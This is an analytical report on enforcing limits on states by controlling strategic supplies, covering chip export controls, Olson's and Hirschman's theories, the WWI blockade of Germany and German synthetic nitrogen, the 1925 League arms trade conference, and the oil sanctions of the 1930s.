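# Enforcing limits on states by controlling strategic supplies: blockades, embargoes and chip export controls

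## What supply controls are and when they bind

A supply control is a measure that one or more states use to limit what another state can build or do, by withholding a good it needs. Britain kept Chilean nitrates, a raw material for explosives and fertiliser, from reaching Germany in the First World War. The United States stopped oil sales to Japan in 1941, and since 2018 it has tightened the rules on which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy. Each of these goods is a strategic input, meaning a material, part, machine or service without which some military or industrial capability cannot start or keep running.

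Governments withhold strategic inputs in several ways. A blockade uses force or the threat of it, usually at sea, to stop goods from reaching a state. It requires a navy, and it also stops cargoes from neutral countries that would otherwise keep trading. An embargo bans the sale of particular goods to a particular state. It can be imposed without ships, but it binds only the suppliers that join it. An export control requires a government licence before a listed good can leave the country or pass from one foreign owner to another. Officials can approve one buyer and refuse another, and if they refuse every licence for one country, the control is in effect an embargo.

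Some export controls apply outside the country that imposes them. According to Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls*, American rules also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set minimum of controlled American content, and some goods that foreign firms make directly with controlled American technology. These extraterritorial rules are meant to stop foreign firms from selling what American firms may not. Allies resent them, and some goods always reach the target through third countries, smugglers or gaps in the law, a problem usually called leakage.

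### Limit, delay, coercion

Governments use supply controls for different purposes, and much of the argument over whether the controls work comes from judging one purpose by the standard of another. A government may want to hold the target to a limit, such as a maximum number of warheads, aircraft or chips, for as long as the limit matters. It may want only to delay the target, to keep a lead or to arm itself in the meantime. Or it may want to coerce the target by causing enough hardship that it gives up some policy, often one unrelated to the withheld good.

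Delay is the easiest aim to achieve, since a control that collapses after five years has still provided five years of delay. Dallas cites one verdict that American controls on commercial technology for China, such as satellites, were "at best a tool of delay". Limiting a state is harder because the control has to outlast the target's efforts to replace the good. Coercion depends on how much the target's government minds the loss, which trade statistics do not record. Most sanctions since 1945 that aimed to change a state's behaviour without bloodshed seem to have failed, according to a VoxEU column on the economics of the Second World War, and the American oil sanctions of 1941 helped to bring on the attack on Pearl Harbor.

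### What the target has at home

How long a target can hold out depends first on whether it already has the raw material and whether it already has the industry to turn that material into something usable. Together, these give four possible positions.

| | Has the industry | Lacks the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the raw material** | China and rare earths: about 60% of the world's ore and at least 85% of the processing | Democratic Republic of Congo and cobalt: about 70% of the world's ore, with most refining done in China |
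| **Lacks the raw material** | China and cobalt: about 80% of the world's refining, mostly on foreign ore | Libya and enriched uranium, until 2003: bought both uranium concentrate and centrifuges abroad |

The mineral shares come from *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure*, a chapter of an online book. China appears in two cells because a state's position depends on the good in question. A producing state, one that can make useful quantities of the controlled good at home, normally belongs in the left-hand column. A country with ore but no refineries has to import the finished material, though it can withhold its ore from others. A country that has the industry but lacks ore is vulnerable to whoever owns the mines, unless its engineers find a different raw material, as German chemists did in the First World War when they replaced Chilean nitrates with nitrogen from the air.

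### An illustration: when a control bites

A little arithmetic shows why home production matters so much. The numbers are invented and describe no real country.

Suppose a state needs N units of a good each year, makes D at home, receives L through leakage and holds a stock S when the control begins. It covers the annual shortfall of N − D − L from the stock, which runs out after S/(N − D − L) years. The control then binds, because the state has to do without the missing units. It keeps binding until the substitution time has passed, which is how long the state needs to replace the denied good with its own production or with something else.

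Suppose a state needs 100 units a year (N), still gets 20 a year despite the control (L), and has a stock of 120 (S). If it produces nothing at home (D = 0), it draws 80 a year from its stock and runs out after 1.5 years. If it needs 8 years to build its own supply, the control binds for the remaining 6.5. If the state instead produces 60 a year at home and needs only 4 years to build the rest of its supply, it draws 20 a year and its stock would last 6 years. The new plants are running two years before the stock would run out, so the control never binds.

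Supply controls cannot push a state's annual supply below its home output plus leakage. This floor is 20 units for the non-producing state and 80 for the producing one. If the controlling governments want to hold the target to 50 units a year, they can do so against the non-producing state once its stock is gone. They cannot do so against the producing state, even if its new plants take twenty years to build, because it will always have 80 units a year.

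More serious models also divide stock by shortfall. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) estimates how much crude oil importers would lose if a closure removed 90% of the traffic through a strait. Japan would lose 84% of its supply, South Korea 63–65%, India 43–44%, China 33–37%, and the European importers and the United States between 5% and 12%. Thirty days of reserves would last Japan about 36 days, China between 80 and 90, and the European importers and the United States eight months or more. These figures are measures of exposure, not forecasts, because the model assumes that oil keeps moving along its usual routes in fixed proportions.

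The illustration leaves a good deal out, and the omissions do not all favour the same side:

- Substitutes rarely arrive all at once. If the non-producing state's own output grows evenly from zero to 80 over the 8 years, the control bites after about 1.7 years, hardly later than before. But the state goes short of 200 units in total instead of 520.
- Need can fall. If the government rations the good and gets by on 60 a year, the stock lasts 3 years and the control holds for 5.
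- Need can also grow. Double it to 200 for the producing state and the old floor of 80 covers less than half. The stock is gone in a year, and a control that never bit now does. This matters for any good whose military or commercial use is expanding fast.
- Leakage moves too, up as smugglers learn the routes and down as customs officers do.

### Olson: few goods are essential

An influential theory of economic warfare rests on rationing. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the American economist Mancur Olson asked how Britain, which relied on imported food, had avoided famine in the Napoleonic War and both World Wars. He attributed this to substitution. Nearly every good has many uses, some vital and some trivial, and a state that loses part of its supply gives up the trivial ones. Olson therefore argued that only particular uses of a good are necessities, never the good itself.

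According to the VoxEU column, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad before the Second World War. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, and extra home production made up only part of the loss. Yet calories per person stayed essentially constant throughout the war, and after a dip in late 1939 food stocks never fell below their pre-war level.

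Olson had already made this argument about bombing. Allied analysts thought ball bearings were essential to German arms production, and between August and October 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's capacity. This had almost no observed effect on war production. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so industry switched to plain ones there, kept the remaining ball bearings for the uses that needed them, and rebuilt capacity in scattered places. Planners who assumed that each tank needs a fixed quantity of each input had left no room for this kind of substitution.

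Olson thought economic warfare disappoints mainly when the target is rich, so that it has many inessential uses to cut, and when the interruption is partial, so that enough is left for the essential ones. In 1944, the Allies cut Germany's oil supply below what its essential uses required. Germany had no natural oil reserves and had built plants to make synthetic fuel. It lost access to the Romanian fields in August, while repeated bombing of the plants pushed output below consumption. By December, the plan for the Ardennes offensive relied on capturing Allied fuel.

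In the earlier arithmetic, N should be the need that remains after a government has cut everything it can bear to cut, and outsiders tend to overestimate it. It is less clear that this applies to a specialised machine with one use and no simpler substitute, because some of the demand for food and bearings could be cut or met with simpler versions.

### Hirschman: dependence is the lack of an alternative

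Olson asked how a target copes with being cut off. Two decades earlier, the economist Albert Hirschman had asked where the power to cut it off comes from. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he argued that it comes from asymmetry. Trade gives one state influence over another when the second would find it much harder to replace the first than the first would to replace the second. Hirschman also described a supply effect, through which a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its purchases towards reliable partners. In a recent column on interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen sees the same behaviour today in rare-earth stockpiles and the drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

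Hirschman's idea was about substitution, but he and most of those who followed him measured trade flows, which are far easier to count. In *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried to model substitution directly. Using a table of the world economy with eighty countries and fifty industries, they simulated cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries in turn, leaving a small share in place because no sanction stops all trade. They let buyers and sellers redirect part of the lost business to their existing partners, then recorded what each side lost.

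In the median pair of countries, a rupture does more than four times as much damage to one country as to the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a rupture with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. The size of the economies explains much of this imbalance, and the bilateral trade balance explains almost none of it. The model holds prices fixed and estimates the loss on the day of the break, so it cannot show the effects five years later. It also divides the economy into only fifty industries, which is too coarse to isolate a single type of machine.

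On the question of time, Hirschman came to doubt his own book. In *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, Hirschman (2009) argued that the weaker party has a countervailing advantage because the relationship matters more to it, so it works harder to escape than the stronger party works to keep it in. A cut-off is an urgent problem for the target's ministries but only one of many concerns for the supplier.

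### Concentration, and what it misses

Hirschman's book also measured how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. A close relative of that measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (or Herfindahl index), is now the standard gauge of supplier concentration, the extent to which a few firms or countries supply the world with a good. The index is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopolist scores 10,000, two suppliers with 90% and 10% score 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, and four suppliers with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500. Squaring makes large shares count for more, so a market dominated by one supplier scores higher than a market split evenly among the same number of suppliers.

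A high score alone does not show that a step in a supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers hold it, and it is so hard to replace, that closing it stops the steps after it. Suppose the world makes 1,000 units a year and the 10% supplier stays outside the control. A target that needs 100 units can in principle get them all from that supplier. The index also depends on what counts as one supplier. Four equal firms in four allied countries score 2,500, but if their governments refuse licences together, the target faces a single supplier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point about the minerals used in AI hardware, where the unit that matters is a country with a near-monopoly over refining that exerts its power through export licences, not prices.

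*Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* sets four conditions for a chokepoint: production is concentrated in few places or firms, substitutes are technically difficult, important industries depend on the good, and new capacity takes years to build. Americans import nearly all their coffee and bananas, but nobody could coerce Washington by withholding either, because neither good meets all four conditions.

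### Weaponized interdependence and its critics

The political scientists Farrell and Newman put chokepoints at the centre of policy debate with *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They argued that a globalised economy looks more like a set of networks than like Hirschman's pairs of countries. Firms seeking scale and convenience route their business through whichever intermediary already has the most connections, so networks in finance, data and production develop a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. Nobody designed the hubs as weapons, but a government with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

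Even a well-located state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In bank messaging, which runs largely through a cooperative called SWIFT, the United States and its allies could collect information and cut countries off, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, Washington had the legal means to gather data but not to make companies shut a country out. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

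Farrell and Newman say in a footnote that their theory probably doesn't cover commodities with many suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure, a limit that later enthusiasts often overlooked. The theory fits wheat much less well than it fits bank messaging or chipmaking, where a few firms perform steps that nobody else can.

The most common reply is that policymakers mistake market share for power. An essay from the IMF (2026) applies this point to American dominance in finance. A Chinese alternative with 10% of the market would look negligible by the usual measures, yet it would be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure that the dominant power could apply. The first small alternative therefore reduces the dominant power's leverage by much more than its market share suggests.

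Dallas raises a different concern, that market share is a reliable measure of leverage only if the supply chain is linear and the target cannot do without the final product. Where firms innovate in loose alliances, a target can redesign the product or reach the same military end by another route, and a strong position in the old product becomes what Dallas calls a "mirage" chokepoint. Ansgar Baums goes further in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), arguing that "chokepoint" has no clear definition, that people use it interchangeably with "leading position", and that denying a good is the best way to make someone replace it. Much of the support for this comes from managers at chip firms, who lose sales when governments impose controls, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

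Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and Baums concedes that controls may give a temporary advantage, so they disagree about how long substitution takes, which differs from good to good. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet lithography tool, the machine that prints the finest chip patterns, before 2030 at the earliest. That is a long time for a technology in which Baums's industry sources expected rivals to catch up. But Pham and Scholten share the worry that controls speed up the search for substitutes, above all when governments apply them broadly and inconsistently. The illustration treated the substitution time as fixed, but controls can shorten it. If the control spurs the non-producing state to finish its plants in 5 years instead of 8, the control holds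 for 3.5 years instead of 6.5.

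## The blockade of Germany and the arms trade conference, 1914 to 1925

Between 1914 and 1919 Britain and its allies tried to cut Germany off from overseas trade. Germany had a leading chemical industry and grew most of its own food, but it had no nitrate deposits, little oil and too few fats. The blockade therefore tested how far a state can use its industry to make up for raw materials it lacks. After the war the victors tried to control the arms trade, a milder measure, and states without arms factories objected that the controls would mainly restrict them.

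### How the blockade worked

Navies traditionally blockaded a country by stationing warships off its ports. By 1913 mines, submarines and coastal artillery had made this too dangerous, so the British Admiralty planned instead to close the exits from the North Sea at the English Channel and between Scotland and Norway. Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, reports that German merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week of the outbreak of war. The Allies captured 245 of about 1,500 vessels, another 1,059 lay in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

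Neutral ships could still carry German cargo, so the Allies drew up lists of contraband, goods bound for an enemy that a state at war may seize from neutral ships. In August 1914 Britain listed arms and explosives as absolute contraband, which the navy could seize no matter who in Germany was to receive them. Food and fuel were conditional contraband, which it could seize only if they were meant for the armed forces. Britain soon lengthened the lists, adding more ingredients of explosives in December. According to *Evasion or Enforcement*, it also relied on the doctrine of continuous voyage, under which cargo bound for a neutral port counts as enemy trade if it will travel on to the enemy. A British wartime account in *Nelson's history of the war. Vol. XI* adds that officials applied the doctrine to food and fuel whenever the ship's papers named no final recipient.

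In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around Britain a military area and began sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain and France replied by banning all goods going to or from Germany, now including food for civilians, and a British order of 11 March put the ban into effect. British ministers at first avoided the word "blockade" in public because their distant patrols did not meet the legal definition, but in February 1916 they set up a Ministry of Blockade.

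The Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which grew from eight ships to forty, patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. Its crews sent suspect ships to Kirkwall in Orkney, and later to Lerwick or Stornoway, where customs officers recorded the cargo, its owner and its destination. A committee in London then released the ship, had part of the cargo unloaded, or sent both ship and cargo to a prize court, which ruled on seized property. The navy could not stop every ship, so it relied on informants, consuls and clerks who collected cargo lists and reported on merchants, banks and insurers in neutral countries. The Allies also blacklisted neutral firms they suspected of trading with the enemy and refused to do business with them. 1914-1918-Online's *Sea Transport and Supply* lists both the blacklists and the blockade as part of the Allied campaign.

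### Leakage through the neutrals

In the first year, much of the lost trade only changed its route. Between 1913–14 and 1914–15, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million, almost exactly offsetting the loss.

Neutral governments had banned the re-export of some imported goods, but most of them kept the right to grant exemptions, as *Nelson's history of the war. Vol. XI* complains. Britain therefore made agreements with merchants' associations, which policed their own members in return for reliable access to the goods and markets of the British Empire. In June 1915 France proposed limiting neutral countries' imports to pre-war levels, and the Allies then reached agreements of this kind with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden.

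The quotas limited what a neutral country imported but not what it grew. Dutch farmers sold their own produce to Germany, and the Netherlands imported food from overseas to replace it. In the first half of 1916, Dutch food worth 5 million gold marks reached Germany every day. Kramer estimates that this may have been as much as 28.5% of German imports by value. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told a secret meeting of politicians that without such supplies Germany would have lost the war early that year.

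By autumn 1916 the British had persuaded the Dutch to limit these exports. Then in April 1917 the United States, until then the largest neutral supplier, entered the war. From July it imposed a nearly total embargo on the Netherlands, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing. Kramer's figures for Germany's whole foreign trade, in billions of marks at constant prices, follow the same course:

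| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 10.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Exports | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Direct overseas trade had almost stopped, so nearly all of Germany's imports after 1914 came from or through neighbouring countries. Imports recovered a little in 1916, the year of the large Dutch deliveries, and fell by a third in 1917. By volume the fall was steeper, and Kramer puts imports in 1918 at about a fifth of the pre-war level.

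The navy was only part of the cause. Germany needed exports to pay for its imports, and by 1917 it was at war with countries that had bought 5.7 billion of its 10 billion marks of annual exports. Kramer attributes roughly half of the collapse in exports to the loss of these customers. The blockade accounts for some of the rest, but the German government also banned many exports and converted factories to war production.

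### Nitrogen

A shortage of nitrogen might have ended the war early. Explosives makers needed nitrogen in the form of nitric acid, which they made mainly from Chilean nitrate, or saltpetre. According to Bastias Saavedra (*Nitrate*, 2014), Germany took 32.9% of Chile's exports in 1913 and none from 1915.

Germany used compounds containing 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, according to Travis (2015) in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. Of this nitrogen, 116,000 tons came from Chile and 92,000 from ammonia that German gasworks recovered as a by-product. The rest came from Norwegian nitrate (4,500), calcium cyanamide, a fertiliser made by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen (6,000), and ammonia from the new Haber-Bosch process (4,000). Domestic sources therefore covered about 46% of peacetime use, and the war increased the need for nitrogen.

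The German army had planned for a quick victory. When the front stopped moving in September 1914, officials calculated that the army would need at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month. It had found over 20,000 tons of saltpetre that the retreating Belgians had left at Antwerp, but this was far too little for a long war. The chemists Emil Fischer and Fritz Haber warned the War Ministry of the shortage. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had to explain to senior officers how explosives were made, and was struck by how little they knew. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, and Germany's direct supply of saltpetre from Chile ended.

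Haber and Bosch had already done the hardest part of the work. In 1909 Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to form ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction needs high pressure to give a useful yield, and a catalyst to run fast enough. Haber's apparatus worked at about 200 atmospheres and stood less than a metre high. To scale the process up to a factory, BASF ran more than two thousand tests to find a cheap iron catalyst, and Bosch designed a double-walled reactor because hot hydrogen under pressure made ordinary steel brittle. The plant at Oppau opened in September 1913 and produced 20 tons of ammonia a day, all for fertiliser.

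According to BASF's *1914*, the company had developed synthetic ammonia to feed a growing population. Explosives required nitric acid, which factories made by oxidising the ammonia over a catalyst and absorbing the resulting gas in water. The usual catalyst was platinum, which Germany had bought from Russia, now an enemy, so the substitute for Chilean nitrate depended on another import that Germany had lost. By 1914 BASF's chemists had found alternative catalysts based on iron oxide and bismuth. In October 1914 Bosch promised the military that an enlarged Oppau plant would meet its contract the following spring, and in January 1915 the government agreed a subsidy of six million marks. BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May, five months after the last direct supply from Chile.

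Travis gives figures for the growing output at several dates. The table converts them to tons of nitrogen a year, taking ammonia as 82% nitrogen by weight and cyanamide as about a fifth.

| | Haber-Bosch | Cyanamide |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Mid-1914 | 6,000 | about 6,000 |
| Early 1917 | about 74,000 | – |
| 1918 | about 195,000 | about 120,000 |

The 1913 figures are for consumption, and the 1918 figures are rates the plants reached near the end of the war, when the Oppau ammonia works was making 250 tons a day and a second works, at Leuna, was making 400. Kramer gives a similar peak for BASF, 200,000 tons. At the 1918 rates, the two processes together made more nitrogen than Germany had used from all sources in 1913.

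For much of the war, German munitions depended heavily on cyanamide, but popular accounts tend to give Haber-Bosch all the credit. Cyanamide producers already had experience with their process, and the Hoechst company turned much of their output into nitric acid. As late as 1918 Hoechst was making 375 tons of the acid a day and BASF 140, though some of Hoechst's ammonia came from BASF's Haber-Bosch plant at Oppau.

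Kramer says that by the end of 1915 German industry was producing 90% of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70% of what farms demanded. The farm figure may be too high, since the Oppau plant did not approach full output until the beginning of 1917 and the Leuna plant had not yet opened. Even if it is right, farms were left much shorter of nitrogen than explosives factories were. Bastias Saavedra repeats a claim that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have lost the war by 1915 because of a munitions shortage.

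In the terms of the earlier illustration, Germany's substitution time was about a year, but only because it had spent the previous five years getting Haber's process out of the laboratory. If the blockade had come in 1909, Haber's apparatus would still have been on a laboratory bench and the first German cyanamide works would only just have been opening.

### Food

Between 478,500 and 800,000 German civilians died during the war from diseases linked to hunger and malnutrition. Many historians have blamed the blockade, but Kramer argues that it was not the main cause, and most of his evidence concerns conditions inside Germany. A German commission calculated in December 1914 that Germany imported 20% of its calories, 20% of its animal protein and 42% of its fats. The loss of those imports hurt, but home production fell too. The area planted with wheat shrank by 32.3% during the war, and the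 area under potatoes by 31.3%. The army had taken two-thirds of male farm workers and many of the horses. A shortage of fertiliser reduces the harvest from each field but does not explain why so many fields went unplanted.

The remaining food was also badly distributed. The government set maximum prices, so farmers held back potatoes and grain, fed them to livestock or sold them on the black market. In the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, city dwellers lived on swedes while country districts kept their own supplies. Food was somewhat more plentiful in 1918, when the blockade was tightest, though the diet contained less fat and protein. Russia, which had exported large amounts of food before the war, had severe shortages in its cities by 1916 for many of the same reasons.

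Kramer's case is weaker on fats. Before the war Germany consumed 1.86 million tons of fats and oils a year and produced 1.1 million. It imported 97% of its vegetable fats and oils, and nearly half the oilseed came from the British Empire. Kramer points out that what Germans called the blockade was largely a refusal by enemies to sell, which this report calls an embargo. But oilseed also came from Argentina, the Dutch East Indies and China, and without British patrols, neutral merchants could have carried it to Rotterdam and on to Germany. Germany lost its imported fats because its main suppliers embargoed it and a blockade cut off the others.

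### A missing material and a missing industry

Air is about four-fifths nitrogen, so every country in the war had the raw material for synthetic nitrogen compounds. Few had the industry to make them, and the Allies never matched the German plants during the war. Britain and France could rely on nitrate from Chile as long as their ships got through. If German submarines had cut that route, Britain would have been worse off than Germany, which had also lost Chilean nitrate but knew how to replace it.

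Germany's strong chemical industry did not help with every shortage. Germany had imported 90% of its oil before the war, and it did not yet have a process for making synthetic fuel in quantity. Romania, which Germany partly occupied, replaced only some of the oil it had imported from America. In mid-October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, wrote that lorries were short of fuel and that he expected the air force to be grounded within two months if Austria left the war and Romanian petrol stopped. Rubber and lubricants were also running out. But Germany still had enough copper and other non-ferrous metals to make munitions for at least another year, because it had large stocks, conquered territory and smelters that had trebled their output.

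The blockade did not cap Germany's explosives production, the limit that mattered most in 1915. By the last year of the war it was limiting the army's mobility, but Kramer concludes that the Allies won on the battlefield before Germany ran out of fuel.

### The League's arms conference

Lord Robert Cecil, Britain's wartime Minister of Blockade, became a leading figure in the League of Nations and helped to prepare its plan to control the arms trade. Twenty-eight states had signed an earlier convention at Saint-Germain in 1919 that provided for controls and publicity on arms sales, but it failed. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, blames the failure on the United States, which ignored the convention. American officials noted in a 1924 letter that Britain, France, Italy and Japan had not ratified it either (U.S. State Department, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in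 Switzerland (Gibson)*). Cecil told the House of Lords in May 1925 that it was no use for four out of five producing countries to accept such an arrangement if the fifth stayed free to do as it liked (Hansard, 1925).

The League's new draft required a government licence for every export of weapons of war, allowed such exports only to governments, and obliged states to make the trade public. It came close to banning imports in some regions, mostly colonial ones. In 1924, American officials had objected to an article that would have let a territory under another power's "tutelage" buy arms only from that power. They wrote that the United States was itself born of revolution and did not want to promise never to arm an oppressed people.

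Delegates met in Geneva in May and June 1925, and the countries that imported their weapons soon complained of unequal treatment. The British Library's *File 1355/1917 Pt 6 'Arms Traffic Convention'* records the Greek objections. The Greek delegate said that the convention would place small importing countries "under a sort of tutelage of the Great Powers", which would issue the licences and could attach economic or political conditions to them. Imports would be public, so everyone would learn what weapons small states had, while the great powers could arm in secret from their own factories. The delegate expected small states to build arms factories to avoid the licences and publicity, which would increase the world's armaments. Greece would sign only a convention based on equality, and it would not accept the disarming of non-producing states before their security had been settled.

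Cecil answered that governments would remain free to buy arms where they liked. That was true of the text, but a licensing system makes it easy to refuse a sale. The American letter of 1924 had said that the powers could stop all shipments to an area, if conditions there called for it, by declining to issue licences. The Greek delegation had read the draft correctly on this point.

Sweden's delegate, Hennings, objected to the publicity requirement but not to licences, since his country already had a fairly strict licensing system. He argued that a country without an arms industry would have to publish every weapon it bought, while a large producer could equip its whole army without the public finding out. Countries with arms industries too big for their home market would also be exposed, because they had to export to keep their factories open.

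On 7 May the Greek delegates proposed basing the convention on equality between producing and non-producing countries. Lord Onslow, who led the British delegation, reported this to London in a telegram kept in the same British Library file. Romania's delegate also told him that small countries bordering on Russia would have to publish their purchases while Russia kept its own secret.

The American delegate, Theodore Burton, said the United States would accept a convention that obliged producing states to publish how many arms they made. Cecil told the Lords that this would put everybody on equal terms as far as publicity went, though he could not say whether Britain would agree. Burton's offer would have met most of the Swedish complaint, but it did not address the power to refuse a licence, which was the first half of the Greek complaint.

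Producers also protected their own trade. Britain moved to take warships and aircraft out of the convention, arguing that nobody can hide the export of a warship and that no definition of military aircraft can exclude civil ones. The Indian delegates noted in their report, included in the British Library's *League of Nations, Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade* (1925), that France was pressing for aircraft to be included while using the British argument, that the two kinds of aircraft cannot be told apart, in talks over an arms embargo on China. Belgium, an arms producer, obstructed limits on sporting guns and pistols throughout the conference. The Turkish delegate said openly that he did not intend to sign, because he thought the convention went much too far in limiting non-producing countries.

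### What became of the convention

The conference adopted the convention on 17 June 1925. It required publicity for the arms trade but did not require producers to publish what they made, and the conference left manufacture to a separate declaration. The convention never entered into force, and arms-producing states caused most of the delay. In December 1929, the British foreign secretary told the Commons that France and the Netherlands were the only arms-producing countries known to have ratified it (Hansard, 1929). Britain also ratified it, but a minister explained that this was on condition that nine other states did so, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan (Hansard).

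By February 1931 eleven states had ratified (Hansard, 1931). China, Egypt, Liberia, the Netherlands, Spain and Venezuela had done so without conditions. Britain, France, Denmark and Sweden had made their ratifications depend on those of other powers. Britain's conditions included ratification by Sweden, which was itself waiting for others. Poland, another of Russia's neighbours, ratified but suspended two articles for itself.

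China, Egypt, Liberia and Venezuela bought their weapons abroad and ratified without conditions, which does not fit well with the Greek view that non-producing states would refuse. Greece, Turkey and Romania, which had complained at Geneva, are not on the list. Fear of a neighbour seems to explain the refusals better than the lack of an arms industry. The conference also produced the Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, which applied the same rule to producers and importers and entered into force in 1928.

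The other part of the Greek prediction, that importers would become producers, was never properly tested. No government ever issued a licence under the convention, so it cannot have driven anyone to build an arms factory. The nearest evidence is Germany's nitrogen industry, which expanded enormously because of the blockade. But Germany already had the chemists, the machine builders and a working plant, and it faced a complete cut-off in wartime. A state that could still buy under licence would have had much less reason to spend money on factories. Many of the small states that felt exposed in 1925 also lacked the means, since, as Zanders notes, their industrial and scientific base was too small to prepare for an aggressor in time. The prediction was most plausible for importers that already had substantial industry, and later controls on nuclear technology, which did take effect, were a harder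 test of it.

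## Oil, rubber and the sanctions of 1935 to 1945

The League of Nations never got its arms convention into force, but in 1935 it imposed broad economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia. Over the next ten years, three other industrial powers lost, or had reason to fear losing, a raw material they could not produce in quantity. For Japan and Germany the material was oil, and for the United States it was natural rubber. Each of the four countries' responses depended on its stocks, what its chemists could make and how near its army was to another source.

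| | Dependence on imports | Stocks | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, oil, 1935–36 | nearly all | 3 to 3½ months | none that mattered | no oil embargo; Italy won the war in seven months |
| Japan, oil, 1941 | about nine-tenths | about 18 months for the fleet at war | fuel from coal, which failed | seized the Dutch East Indies, then lost the sea route home |
| Germany, oil, 1939–45 | about 70% in 1938 | about 33 million barrels in 1939 | fuel from coal, 5.7 million tons in 1943 | fought for nearly five years before bombing broke the supply |
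| United States, natural rubber, 1942 | all of it, over nine-tenths from Asia | about 8 months at 1941 rates of use | synthetic rubber, 763,000 tons in 1944 | rationed rubber until the new plants took over |

### Italy and the missing oil sanction

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. From 18 November, League members refused to sell it arms, lend it money or buy its goods. They also banned exports of some war materials, but only those that came mainly from League members. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, the League discussed adding oil, coal, pig iron and steel in early November, postponed the decision, then dropped the idea in January 1936 because it thought the sanctions would probably be useless. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed an oil sanction again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it.

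Oil was an obvious choice for sanctions against Italy. The country imported all its oil and rubber and 95% of its coal, according to an October 1935 press report, *Efficacy of Trade Ban*. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, found that governments held back partly because they thought an oil embargo might provoke Italy into attacking League members, and partly because France wanted to keep its informal alliance with Rome. Ministers also expected the war in Ethiopia to last more than a year, which seemed to leave time to start with mild measures. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministries drafted a compromise peace, the Hoare-Laval plan, to avoid an oil sanction, according to TWL Ethiopia's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*.

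The United States was the other obstacle because it produced about two-thirds of the world's oil and did not belong to the League. Its neutrality law gave President Roosevelt no power to embargo oil, and American shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

In February 1936 a League committee of experts assessed the likely effect of an oil embargo on Italy, and the American consul in Geneva, Gilbert, cabled the main findings to Washington. Italy had used about 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935 and had three to three and a half months' supply in store or on the way. The committee found that an embargo by League members alone would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy, but that it would work if the United States also held its sales to their normal level before 1935. *Italy's Oil Stocks* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Pahiatua Herald, puts the American share of Italy's oil imports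 in 1931–34 at 6%, so five times that amount would cover nearly a third of Italy's former imports. Banning League members' tankers would have left a similar gap, since Italy's own ships could carry about half its needs and American or German ships the rest.

Italy's oil stocks make it hard to believe that an oil sanction would have forced Mussolini out of Ethiopia "within a week", as he reportedly told Hitler in 1938. Italian forces in East Africa burned 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, and the League's experts put Italy's stocks in December 1935 at 700,000 to 800,000 tons or more. If the army had priority, those stocks would have lasted it nearly two years even at the higher rate. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936.

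An embargo could therefore have worked only by causing hardship in Italy, and the timing would have been tight. If it had begun with the other sanctions on 18 November, Italy's general stocks would have run out around early March, two months before Addis Ababa fell. If the League had waited for its experts' report, the stocks would have lasted until the second half of May.

Ristuccia tried to estimate how much an oil embargo would have hurt Italy. He fitted a model of Italian demand for crude oil to monthly data for 1930 to 1935, then assumed that only the United States kept selling, at whatever level it defined as normal. If that level was about 11,400 tons a month, the most it had ever shipped, Italian industrial output would have fallen by 28% between March and June 1936. The Italian government could have avoided nearly all of this fall by doubling the price of oil relative to wages, which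 would have made firms use less oil. If the level was the average shipment, about 2,000 tons a month, output would have fallen by 80%.

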